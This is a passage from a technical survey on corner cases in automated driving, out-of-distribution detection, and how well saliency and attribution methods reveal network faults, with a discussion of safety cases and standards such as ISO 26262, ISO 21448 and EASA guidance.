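Researchers who study driving usually sort corner cases by what is unusual about them. This scheme goes back to 2020 work by Breitenstein and colleagues, and Schmidt and colleagues describe its levels.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | Pixel values outside the expected range | Overexposure |
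| Domain | The appearance of the whole scene, but not its content | Fog, an unfamiliar country |
| Object | An object of an unknown kind | An unfamiliar animal |
| Scene | Known objects in an unseen number or an odd place | A parked car on a traffic island |
| Scenario | A pattern over several images | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a car |

Their own proposal defines a corner case as an input with near-zero probability under the training data. It reduces the first four levels to two types by treating pixel and domain cases as changes to the whole input, and object and scene cases as unfamiliar content.

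Scenario-level corner cases don't fit Schmidt and colleagues' definition because they can be dangerous without being rare. A training set may contain hundreds of pedestrians stepping out from behind cars, but such a scene is still dangerous because the camera sees the pedestrian too late. Schmidt and colleagues leave sequences to future work. An engineer who used only their definition would omit some of the most dangerous scenes from the test plan.

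The definition also needs a method of estimating probability, because a finite set of training images, taken literally, gives every new photograph probability zero, however ordinary it is. Schmidt and colleagues measure how close a new image is to the training images inside a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They average the output of each channel in the network's encoder over the whole image, which turns the image into a short list of numbers. One detector measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training image, and another fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training images and computes the density at the new one.

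The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes without bad weather. The Gaussian detector had an FPR95 of 0.8% on Indian roads and 0.3% on a collection of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Its FPR95 was 4.5% on Cityscapes images with artificial rain and 64.1% on those with artificial fog.

Differences between cameras may explain much of the low figures. The Indian and bad-weather images come from different cameras than the Cityscapes images, so a detector could separate them without reacting to the weather. The detector did worse with artificial rain and fog, where the camera stays the same. Schmidt and colleagues also suspect that the camera explains the weaker result in rain.

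Averaging the network's own uncertainty over all pixels failed badly at detecting unfamiliar images. On Indian roads, one network's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, was 9.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was usually less uncertain about the Indian roads than about familiar ones.

### Obstacles in fog

Real corner cases can occur together, for example when lost cargo lies on a foggy road. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of obstacles on roads. The table's second and third columns give the fog detector's FPR95, and the last two give the FPR95 of two segmentation networks, U3HS and P2F, at finding the obstacles.

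| Fog density | Fog detector, Cityscapes | Fog detector, Lost and Found | Obstacles, U3HS | Obstacles, P2F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 84.3% | 92.3% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 44.8% | 84.6% | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 7.0% | 47.8% | 40.8% | 17.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect thin fog matters little because thin fog hardly harms the network. This holds for ordinary segmentation on Cityscapes, which got clearly worse only in the thickest fog, but not for the obstacle results of U3HS. Its error rate jumped in the thinnest fog, where the fog detector was almost useless. Its average precision fell only from 55.8% to 51.7%, so the size of the damage depends on the measure. P2F was hardly affected at any fog density.

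### What an attribution means on a rare input

Heatmaps do not show that an input is unlike the training data. At (−10, 0.9) the saliency map is (−1, 0), the same as at (0.5, 0.9), because both inputs lie in the same cell. LIME with a width of 0.5 gives (−1, −1.26) at both. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives (10, 0), which is correct because x1 raised the margin by 10 compared with the baseline. An engineer would see a large number for x1 and a confident decision, but no sign that x1 was never negative in training.

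The inputs used for comparison are unfamiliar too. x1 is negative along the whole path from the baseline to (−10, 0.9), and LIME's samples all have x1 near −10. The nearest boundary point is (−8.77, 4.59), so a counterfactual explanation would compare one unseen input with another. These explanations can accurately describe the network's calculation in a region where nobody has checked whether it gives the right class.

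Some explanation methods black out parts of a photograph to find out which ones affect the network's score. If the photograph shows something rare, such as an overturned lorry, the blacked-out versions are even further from the training data than the original. The score may then change because of the black patches rather than because parts of the lorry are missing.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

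The overall size or shape of a heatmap might reveal that an input is unfamiliar, even though a single heatmap doesn't show this directly. Wu and colleagues tested this with VeriX+, which finds a set of pixels that must keep their values for the decision to be guaranteed. For a fully connected MNIST network, the set averaged 177 pixels when the decision was right and 399 when it was wrong.

Explanations are larger for wrong decisions, probably because these decisions tend to have small margins, so the verifier can free fewer pixels before the decision changes. If so, explanation size measures how easily a decision can change, and only indirectly whether it is wrong. The results on adversarially altered digits support this reading, because explanations for the altered digits that the network classified correctly still averaged 466 pixels, more than for wrong decisions on ordinary digits.

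Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size could help detect wrong decisions, using 500 right and 500 wrong decisions per dataset. Size alone was competitive with confidence alone. A simple classifier that used both correctly identified whether a decision was right or wrong in 82% of cases for MNIST and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

In use, far fewer than half of the network's decisions would be wrong. Suppose a network errs on 5% of its inputs and the alarm is 82% accurate on both correct and wrong decisions. Out of 1,000 inputs, the alarm would flag 41 of the 50 wrong decisions and 171 of the 950 correct ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

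Wu and colleagues also tested a convolutional MNIST network on grey CIFAR-10 photographs and grey traffic signs. Explanation size separated these from digits with an AUROC of 93% and 98%, respectively, better than the network's confidence did. But this advantage may disappear with a more accurate network. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, confidence alone separated digits from grey CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 99.6%. Their ordinarily trained network misclassified 0.5% of the test digits, compared with 3.7% for the network in the VeriX+ test. The image preparation also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Confidence also requires no extra computation, whereas VeriX+ took 42 seconds per image on this network, far too long for a moving car.

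A rare input can also get a smaller explanation than an ordinary one, which makes it look safer. In the two-feature network with ε = 0.7, the explanation of the ordinary input (0.5, 0.9) contains x2. At the rare input (−10, 0.9), the margin can't fall below 9.5 within ε, so the explanation is empty. Photographs shown to a digit classifier happened to get large explanations, but an unfamiliar input with a large margin would get a small one.

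### Attention maps before a car leaves the road

Heatmaps are much faster to compute than verified explanations, so several researchers have used them as warnings while a car is driving. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering error of PilotNet, which steers from camera images. The second network predicted errors better from saliency maps than from the camera images. However, it needs examples of steering errors to learn from, and corner cases provide few of them.

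*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by learning only what normal heatmaps look like. Stocco and colleagues drove a simulated car in sunny weather and computed a SmoothGrad heatmap, which they call an attention map, for each camera image. One version of ThirdEye trains an autoencoder to compress each map to two numbers and rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unusual maps poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the warning score. Two other versions use the map's average value or its derivative as the score. ThirdEye raises an alarm if the highest score in a short window of driving exceeds a threshold. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of windows in sunny weather would cause false alarms.

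They tested it on 349 occasions when the car left the road, either in snow, rain, fog or darkness or because they had deliberately damaged the network. They compared it with SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images instead of the heatmaps. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later repeated the comparison on 265 failures from the same simulations and added deep ensembles. An ensemble consists of several copies of the steering network, trained from different random starting weights, and its warning score is the variance of their steering angles. This variance is the closest equivalent to a confidence score here, since a steering network outputs an angle, not class probabilities.

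The table gives the percentage of failures each method predicted one to three seconds ahead, and then the percentage of its warnings that were correct.

| Method | Stocco and colleagues | Grewal and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ThirdEye, derivative of the heatmap | 99 / 44 | 88 / 24 |
| SelfOracle | 86 / 31 | 79 / 60 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | 94 / 78 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | 94 / 96 |

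ThirdEye predicted more failures than SelfOracle in both studies, but in the second one three quarters of its warnings were false. On the combined score both studies use, which gives more weight to missed failures than to false alarms, ThirdEye scored 85 to SelfOracle's 57 in the first study and 66 to 75 in the second. In the second study, Grewal and colleagues measured the windows by each simulation's actual frame rate and gave every method its own best threshold, which for SelfOracle was stricter than before. Because the ranking reversed under these changes, the two studies provide little evidence on whether heatmaps contain better warnings than camera images.

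The ensembles beat both and were faster. An ensemble of five networks needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye was 105 times slower because it computes a heatmap for every image. However, the failures came from existing recordings in which other networks had driven, so the ensemble probably detected an unusual view of the road rather than uncertainty in the network that was steering.

A much smaller percentage of the warnings would be correct on a real road, where failures are rarer than in the test recordings. If each window lasts one second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means three false alarms a minute. Even if the car left the road once an hour, its driver would get 180 false alarms for each useful one. ThirdEye did best at the 5% threshold, but the ensembles predicted 94% of the failures at a threshold with an expected false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or 3.6 false alarms an hour.

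### The corners of a monitor

A monitor that accepts or rejects inputs has its own decision boundary, which engineers can also test. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies monitors that record the lowest and highest output of each neuron in a layer over the training data. These ranges form a box, or several boxes if the training data fall into clusters, and the monitor rejects any input whose neuron outputs fall outside every box.

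Such a monitor on the inputs of the two-feature network would reject (−10, 0.9), which none of the explanations above would do. But it can miss inputs unlike the training data in the corners of the box. Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 2 in the training data, but x2 is high only when x1 is also high. Then no training example lies near (0, 2). The monitor accepts that input because each feature is within its range, and the network assigns it to B with a margin of 1, although the correct class under the requirements is A.

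A box over n neurons has 2^n corners. Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons in an MNIST network, which gives about a trillion corners, too many to list one by one. They therefore encode each training example as a string of bits that shows which neurons are near the bottom or top of their range. A binary decision diagram, which stores huge sets of strings compactly, then lets them remove the corners that training examples occupy. From the rest, they pick corners whose strings differ from every training string in more than a chosen number of bits.

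They drew ten points from each of 1,000 such corners and passed them through the remaining layers, which classified many of them with high confidence. To fix this, they retrained only the layers after the monitored one to give equal probabilities to all classes at these points, much as ACET does for noise images. The earlier layers stay the same, so the box remains valid. After retraining, the MNIST network's average confidence at the sampled points was 10%, and its test accuracy was 98.84%, compared with 98.80% before.

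It is less clear whether any real image reaches these corners, since the points in them are combinations of neuron outputs, not images. Cheng and colleagues tried to build such images using layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method. They used it to find the part of an image that drove each neuron to its highest or lowest output, hoping to combine the parts. For a 20 km/h sign, the regions for the highest and lowest outputs overlapped too much for this to be practical. A gradient search worked better and in one case changed a correctly classified image of a 1 into one that reached a corner and was classified as a 4. The search often had difficulty reaching small corners, though images that reach them may still exist.

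### Reasons in words

Some newer driving networks write a reason before they plan a path, such as "slowing down for a mattress on the road". Such a reason could help explain a corner case because it names the unusual object. The 2026 test removes the object cited in the reasoning and checks whether the planned path changes. It could be applied to these scenes, but the result would be hard to interpret because removing the mattress also turns a rare scene into an ordinary one. If the car then speeds up, the network may have originally slowed down because it recognized the mattress as an obstacle, or because it detected an unfamiliar patch of pixels, regardless of what they showed.

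A self-driving car might slow down for a mattress on the road and give "mattress" as its reason. An engineer could test whether the network reacted to the mattress itself or only to something unfamiliar by replacing the mattress with an equally unfamiliar but harmless pattern, such as an odd stain on the asphalt. If the car also slows down for the stain and still gives "mattress" as its reason, that reason does not describe what the network reacted to.

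A network's explanation can match its action and still be wrong about the world. A network might mistake the white roof of an overturned lorry for open sky, output the explanation that the road ahead is clear, and drive on. The explanation matches the action, and removing the lorry changes neither, so a test that only compares the two would miss the error. To catch it, the engineer has to compare the explanation with what is on the road.

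## Tests of whether explanations reveal faults

Nobody knows what the right heatmap of a real network would be, so researchers test explanations by damaging a network or its training data on purpose. They then check whether the explanation changes and whether people who see it notice the damage.

### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from output to input. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. The other test shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network is no more accurate than chance on new images, so a heatmap that looks the same for both networks does not explain how images relate to their labels.

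Saliency maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no training data and no network. People can mistake an edge map for an explanation because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird".

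In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the ranking of pixels by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost at once. The method multiplies by x_i − b_i, so the image shapes the map whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection alone is a poor way to judge a heatmap.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the weight test by showing that its outcome depends on the images. If a single object fills the picture, the maps of a trained and a random network may both show that object. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed the test.

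Failing the original test therefore does not prove that a method is useless on every task. Passing proves even less, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, since different weights would give different noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition, and researchers still use both tests as a minimum requirement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its new image classifier change greatly once all its blocks are random.

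### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four faults and tried 15 attribution methods on them.

To test whether explanations reveal reliance on an irrelevant background, the researchers trained a network on birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared in a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the background. An ideal heatmap would therefore give all the importance to the background. On an index of visual similarity where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 explanation methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this ideal, and the other two scored below 0.1. The study also reports scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against each method's own heatmap of the background alone, but this partly compares the methods with themselves.

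To test whether heatmaps reveal wrong labels, one study flipped 10% of the training labels. For mislabelled images, the heatmaps were nearly the same as those from a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The heatmap methods would probably not help an engineer find bad labels. However, the network reached only 93.2% accuracy on its training set. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network may have failed to learn up to two thirds of them, leaving little effect for a heatmap to show.

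**Damaged weights.** Randomising the upper layers of an ImageNet network did not change the explanations from guided backpropagation or from the versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that add up only positive contributions. The upper layers determine where the relevance starts, but the starting point hardly affects how relevance is distributed at the input. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. After four layers, the left-right split is 50.6% to 49.4% if all the relevance starts at the left neuron, and 49.4% to 50.6% if it all starts at the right.

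HUDD's LRP rule also adds up only positive contributions, so its input heatmaps may depend little on the upper layers. This should affect the heatmaps of inner layers less, because they take fewer propagation steps to compute.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on handwritten digits, processed pictures of clothes. Their saliency maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, although the maps' pixel rankings were unrelated. A person looking at the digit network's map would see a clear shirt and no sign that the network had never been trained on clothes.

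Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the network's labels and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the study's median ratings.

| Network | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
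| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Irrelevant background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that it got the dogs' breeds wrong. For the network that relied on the background, most noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. The result may partly reflect the task, since people who know dog breeds don't need a heatmap to spot a wrong label. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same would happen in a field the user does not know.

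### Cues that nobody suspects

Unlike the background experiment, where the researchers knew where to look, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a fault when the engineer does not know where to look. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They classed a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched the decision to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

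The test compares heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the similarity first for the flawed network, which relies on the tag, and then for the normal network, which ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
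| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network relies on it, and for dogs the saliency map highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore only a reason for suspicion, which an engineer can test by removing the tag and running the network again. For the blurred background, none of the methods gave a reliable sign of the fault.

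An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one. On those images, the flawed and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, but 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. They did not compare the maps of two normal networks trained from different random weights, which also differ. A simpler and better reason for their conclusion is that a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture, and the engineer usually has only one network to look at.

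*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. The score can show that explanations contain information about the fault, but a person may still be unable to see that information.

The 2022 study also tested people, this time 200, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tried ranking the most influential training images and using TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives the median rating for the normal network, then the flawed one.

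| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed network, but SmoothGrad and TCAV may have raised some doubt about it. Participants who saw either explanation gave the flawed network a median rating one point below that of the normal one, while participants without explanations rated the two equally. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are ineffective for unsuspecting users is therefore somewhat too strong. With a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the flawed network, and TCAV requires someone to name the cue first.

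Zemni and colleagues got a better result with counterfactuals in their user study of a deliberately flawed driving network. Their participants described how the network behaved, whereas Adebayo's decided whether to recommend a network, so the two studies don't show which kind of explanation is better. None of these participants was debugging a system of their own. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such studies might not transfer to real use.

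### Different networks with the same attribution

These experiments leave open whether a better attribution method would reveal faults. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot, unless the engineer knows something about the network beyond what the attribution shows.

The two-feature network has the margin F = 2 − x1 − 3·max(0, x2 − 1), while a network that meets the requirements exactly has the margin G = 2 − x1. At (0.5, 0.9), both networks have the saliency map (−1, 0) and, with the baseline (0, 0), the Integrated Gradients attribution (−0.5, 0), so an engineer who sees only these attributions cannot tell the faulty network from the correct one. Yet raising x2 by 0.6 brings the faulty network to its decision boundary, whereas no increase in x2 does so for the correct network.

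Suppose she still uses some rule based on the Integrated Gradients attribution to decide whether to raise an alarm about x2. The attribution is the same for both networks, so she raises the alarm with the same probability h for both. She is right about F with probability h and right about G with probability 1 − h. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

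Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. The engineer wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ, and has two possible behaviours in mind, such as "sensitive" and "not sensitive". Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a sensitive network and specificity the probability of recognising an insensitive one, each for the least favourable network of its kind. The theorem states that

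sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every rule that uses only the attribution. This is what "no better than guessing" means here. It rules out a method that works for every network, but it does not imply that the method is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its average at the baseline. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution of its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain saliency map is linear but in general not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. For a small enough δ, the saliency map always gives the correct answer to the question about sensitivity, which in the example means moving x2 by less than 0.1.

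The proof needs only a network whose output depends on a single feature. The two properties require that feature's score to equal the network's output at the input minus its average output at the baseline. Bending the function somewhere between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline can therefore give the feature any score without changing the network near the input.

We can do this to G with the margin H = 2 − x1 + 2·max(0, 0.5 − x2), which equals G wherever x2 is at least 0.5. At the baseline, H is 3 instead of 2, and Integrated Gradients gives (−0.5, −1) at (0.5, 0.9). The score for x2 is now larger in magnitude than the score for x1, although moving x2 by up to 0.4 in either direction has no effect on H.

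The proof requires two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, so that the function has room to bend. The network must also come from a class rich enough to contain such bent functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size do. If the engineer knows that the network is linear, the theorem no longer applies and all these methods give the right answer.

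The theorem also assumes that the baseline is chosen independently of the network, so it does not cover boundary-based Integrated Gradients, whose baseline is the nearest boundary point. That method gives (0.18, 1.32) for F and (1.5, 0) for G. It can distinguish them because its search for the boundary tests inputs near (0.5, 0.9).

Training may never produce such pairs of networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method did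 about as well as guessing.

Each image test changed a single pixel, so the image results are less damaging than they look. One pixel rarely matters to an image classifier, and an engineer is more likely to ask about a whole object, such as a traffic light. The tabular results are better evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem.

### Asking the network directly

The same paper suggests getting around this problem by running the network on changed inputs. One query at (0.5, 1.6) separates F from G, because F gives B there and G gives A.

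A single query can miss a change in the decision elsewhere, but a known limit on how fast the margin can fall guarantees that the decision stays the same for some distance from each query. Suppose the margin never falls by more than 3 per unit of x2. The margin of G at (0.5, 0.9) is 1.5, so the decision cannot change before x2 = 1.4. A query there returns 1.5 again, which rules out a change before 1.9. For F, the query at 1.4 returns 0.3, so the next query is at 1.5, where the margin is zero and the boundary lies.

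Direct queries require many more evaluations when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that contain a watermark, and a network whose output changes no faster than its input. Detecting whether a 5% change in the pixels can shift the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. This is feasible, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries therefore suit an engineer who already has a specific question. She can reduce the number of evaluations by varying one meaningful quantity, such as gaze angle or fog density, instead of separate pixels.

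### Explanations that disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about the same network, but this doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trace much of the disagreement to the methods measuring different quantities. In one of their simulations, the output includes the feature X2 as an added term, and the average value of X2 is 2. For an input with X2 = 2, three methods would give different but correct results on an ideal network. The gradient is 1 because the output rises by 1 per unit of X2. The gradient multiplied by the input is 2, which is X2's contribution compared with zero. Integrated Gradients with the average input as its baseline gives 0 because X2 contributes nothing compared with an average case.

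Disagreement between different models' explanations is harder to interpret. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 tabular datasets. He compared the models' SHAP attributions in pairs on the test inputs for which all five predicted the same class, making 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation between the two attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and the models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8%. For defendants in a well-known crime dataset whom two models both rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

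Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model. Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model paired with the linear one. In another experiment, which he presents as his central evidence, tree models that differed only in their random seed agreed perfectly. But the main study used default settings, under which that kind of tree model draws no random samples during training. If the experiment kept those settings, changing the seed had no effect and the models were identical.

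Neural networks, which appear only in a side experiment, fit his account less well. Two networks of the same type had an average correlation of 0.55, only slightly higher than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree model. The paper also says that disagreement is concentrated near decision boundaries, which would matter a great deal here, but it gives no measurements to support this.

Other work confirms that retraining a neural network can change its explanations. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions of networks trained with different random seeds, although all of them performed well. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) found that networks of similar accuracy on a credit dataset differed in their individual predictions and shared, on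 average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect feature rankings to change after retraining when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two sensors report almost the same thing. One network may rely on the left sensor, while an equally good network relies on the right. A faithful ranking must put the left sensor first for one network and the right sensor first for the other, so it cannot also stay the same when retraining turns one into the other. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it does not rank the two sensors against each other.

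When the explanations of two models disagree, the explanations may be faulty or the models may use different features. Two networks can agree on every test input and still behave differently elsewhere. F and G both assign A to (0.5, 1.1), but the saliency map gives x2 a score of −3 for F and 0 for G. Both maps are right, and the difference between them is a clue to the fault in F. The engineer can check this by changing x2 in the input to both networks and comparing the outputs.

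Black and colleagues prove that for any binary classifier there is another that makes the same decision on every input but has arbitrarily different gradients outside a thin layer around the decision boundary. Because their decisions are identical, the two classifiers share the same boundary, and each input has the same nearest boundary point and counterfactuals under both. For an engineer who cares only about decisions, explanations taken from the boundary are therefore more trustworthy than gradients far from it.

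As a remedy, Black and colleagues train several networks and combine their predictions by vote. Their selective ensemble returns the most common class only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be chance. With ten networks and a 5% error level, the ensemble returns a class if the vote is nine to one but abstains if it is eight to two. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten networks never predicted different classes for the same test input, and they mostly abstained on 1% to 5% of inputs. Averaging over networks also roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on the main measures. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, though, since all ten networks may have learned to rely on the same hospital tag.

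A faithful attribution to an irrelevant feature does not always indicate a fault. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, features that have no statistical relation to the right answer but help the model use another feature. For example, the brightness of tissue in an X-ray may depend on both the tissue and the scanner's exposure, while the brightness of the empty background depends only on the exposure. A good network subtracts the background brightness from the tissue brightness to correct for exposure. A heatmap that highlights the background therefore describes the network correctly, and an engineer who stopped the network from using the background would make it worse.

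### Which explanation exposes which inconsistency

The table brings these results together with the case studies from driving and aviation.

| Inconsistency | Explanations that can expose it | Explanations that can miss it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned boundary off the specified threshold | Counterfactuals measured in the specified unit; clusters of failures sorted by it | Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients, which can be identical for a correct and a faulty network | Clusters from one gaze network; the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues |
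| Different decisions for near-identical inputs | Counterfactual searches; exact maps of two inputs at a time | Attributions for one of the inputs; guarantees for too small a range | Maps of an aircraft-avoidance network; a manual check in which about nine in ten reversals were real violations |
| Right decision for an irrelevant reason | Heatmaps and TCAV, if the cue is visible and the engineer suspects it; counterfactuals | Heatmaps of images without the cue; every method tested on blur | Planted cues and user studies by Adebayo and colleagues; the user study by Zemni and colleagues |
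| Class missing from the specification | Clusters of failures | Explanations of single decisions, which compare only the listed classes | Clusters from one gaze network |

The evidence is strongest for networks that make decisions for irrelevant reasons, where researchers planted the fault, confirmed that the network had learned it, and tested people as well as explanation methods. For misplaced boundaries and missing classes, the evidence comes mainly from examining the failures of a single network. The gaze simulator would make it easy to test a planted boundary fault. Researchers could label the training images as if the threshold were 70 degrees instead of 67.5, give each engineer the original specification and one kind of explanation, and count how many find the 2.5-degree discrepancy.

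## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this monitor detects when the driver looks away from the road". Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until a test, proof or analysis can support each one. According to Zhang and Li's summary of ISO 26262, the argument must show that the system meets its safety requirements and that those requirements are complete. A gaze monitor can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous if the requirements don't cover closed eyes.

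How reliable an explanation must be depends on where the safety case uses it. Before release, engineers can use explanations to look for hazardous conditions, as HUDD does when it groups failures by their heatmaps. If a cluster suggests that the network fails on closed eyes, they can test it on more images of closed eyes. Any failures in those tests are then the evidence, whether or not the heatmaps were faithful, and checking a false lead just takes some time.

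Justifying the choice of tests is more demanding. Suppose the safety case claims that 2,000 test images are enough because they cover every cause of failure the clusters revealed. If the method missed a cause, the claim is wrong, and testing on those images may never reveal the mistake. The same applies to using heatmaps that never highlight the background as evidence that the network ignores it.

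After an incident, investigators want to know why the system made a particular decision. They can check a proposed reason by changing the input and running the network again, if someone kept the original input and the exact version of the software.

### What the standards and laws require

Standards for road vehicles bind a manufacturer only where a law or a contract adopts them. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component has failed but the function as designed cannot handle the situation. For example, a correctly programmed network with a working camera may misjudge the driver's gaze in low sun. Under ISO 21448, engineers have to control the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

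An explanation can help turn an unknown scenario into a known one, but it gives no estimate of how many unknown scenarios remain. An accuracy figure does not provide that estimate either. According to Fahmy and colleagues, the predecessor of ISO 21448 allows engineers to set a numerical accuracy target but warns that they remain liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set. Engineers must therefore know where the system is unsafe, but they may find this out with or without explanations.

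ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles and builds on both standards. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists "AI assurance" and "transparency and explainability" as separate themes. AI assurance calls for evidence that the system does its job safely within its declared operating conditions. Transparency and explainability concerns the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system's limits and outputs. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and a heatmap does not show this coverage.

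EASA's 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* places explanations for developers and investigators under AI assurance. These explanations serve a different purpose from those a pilot receives in flight.

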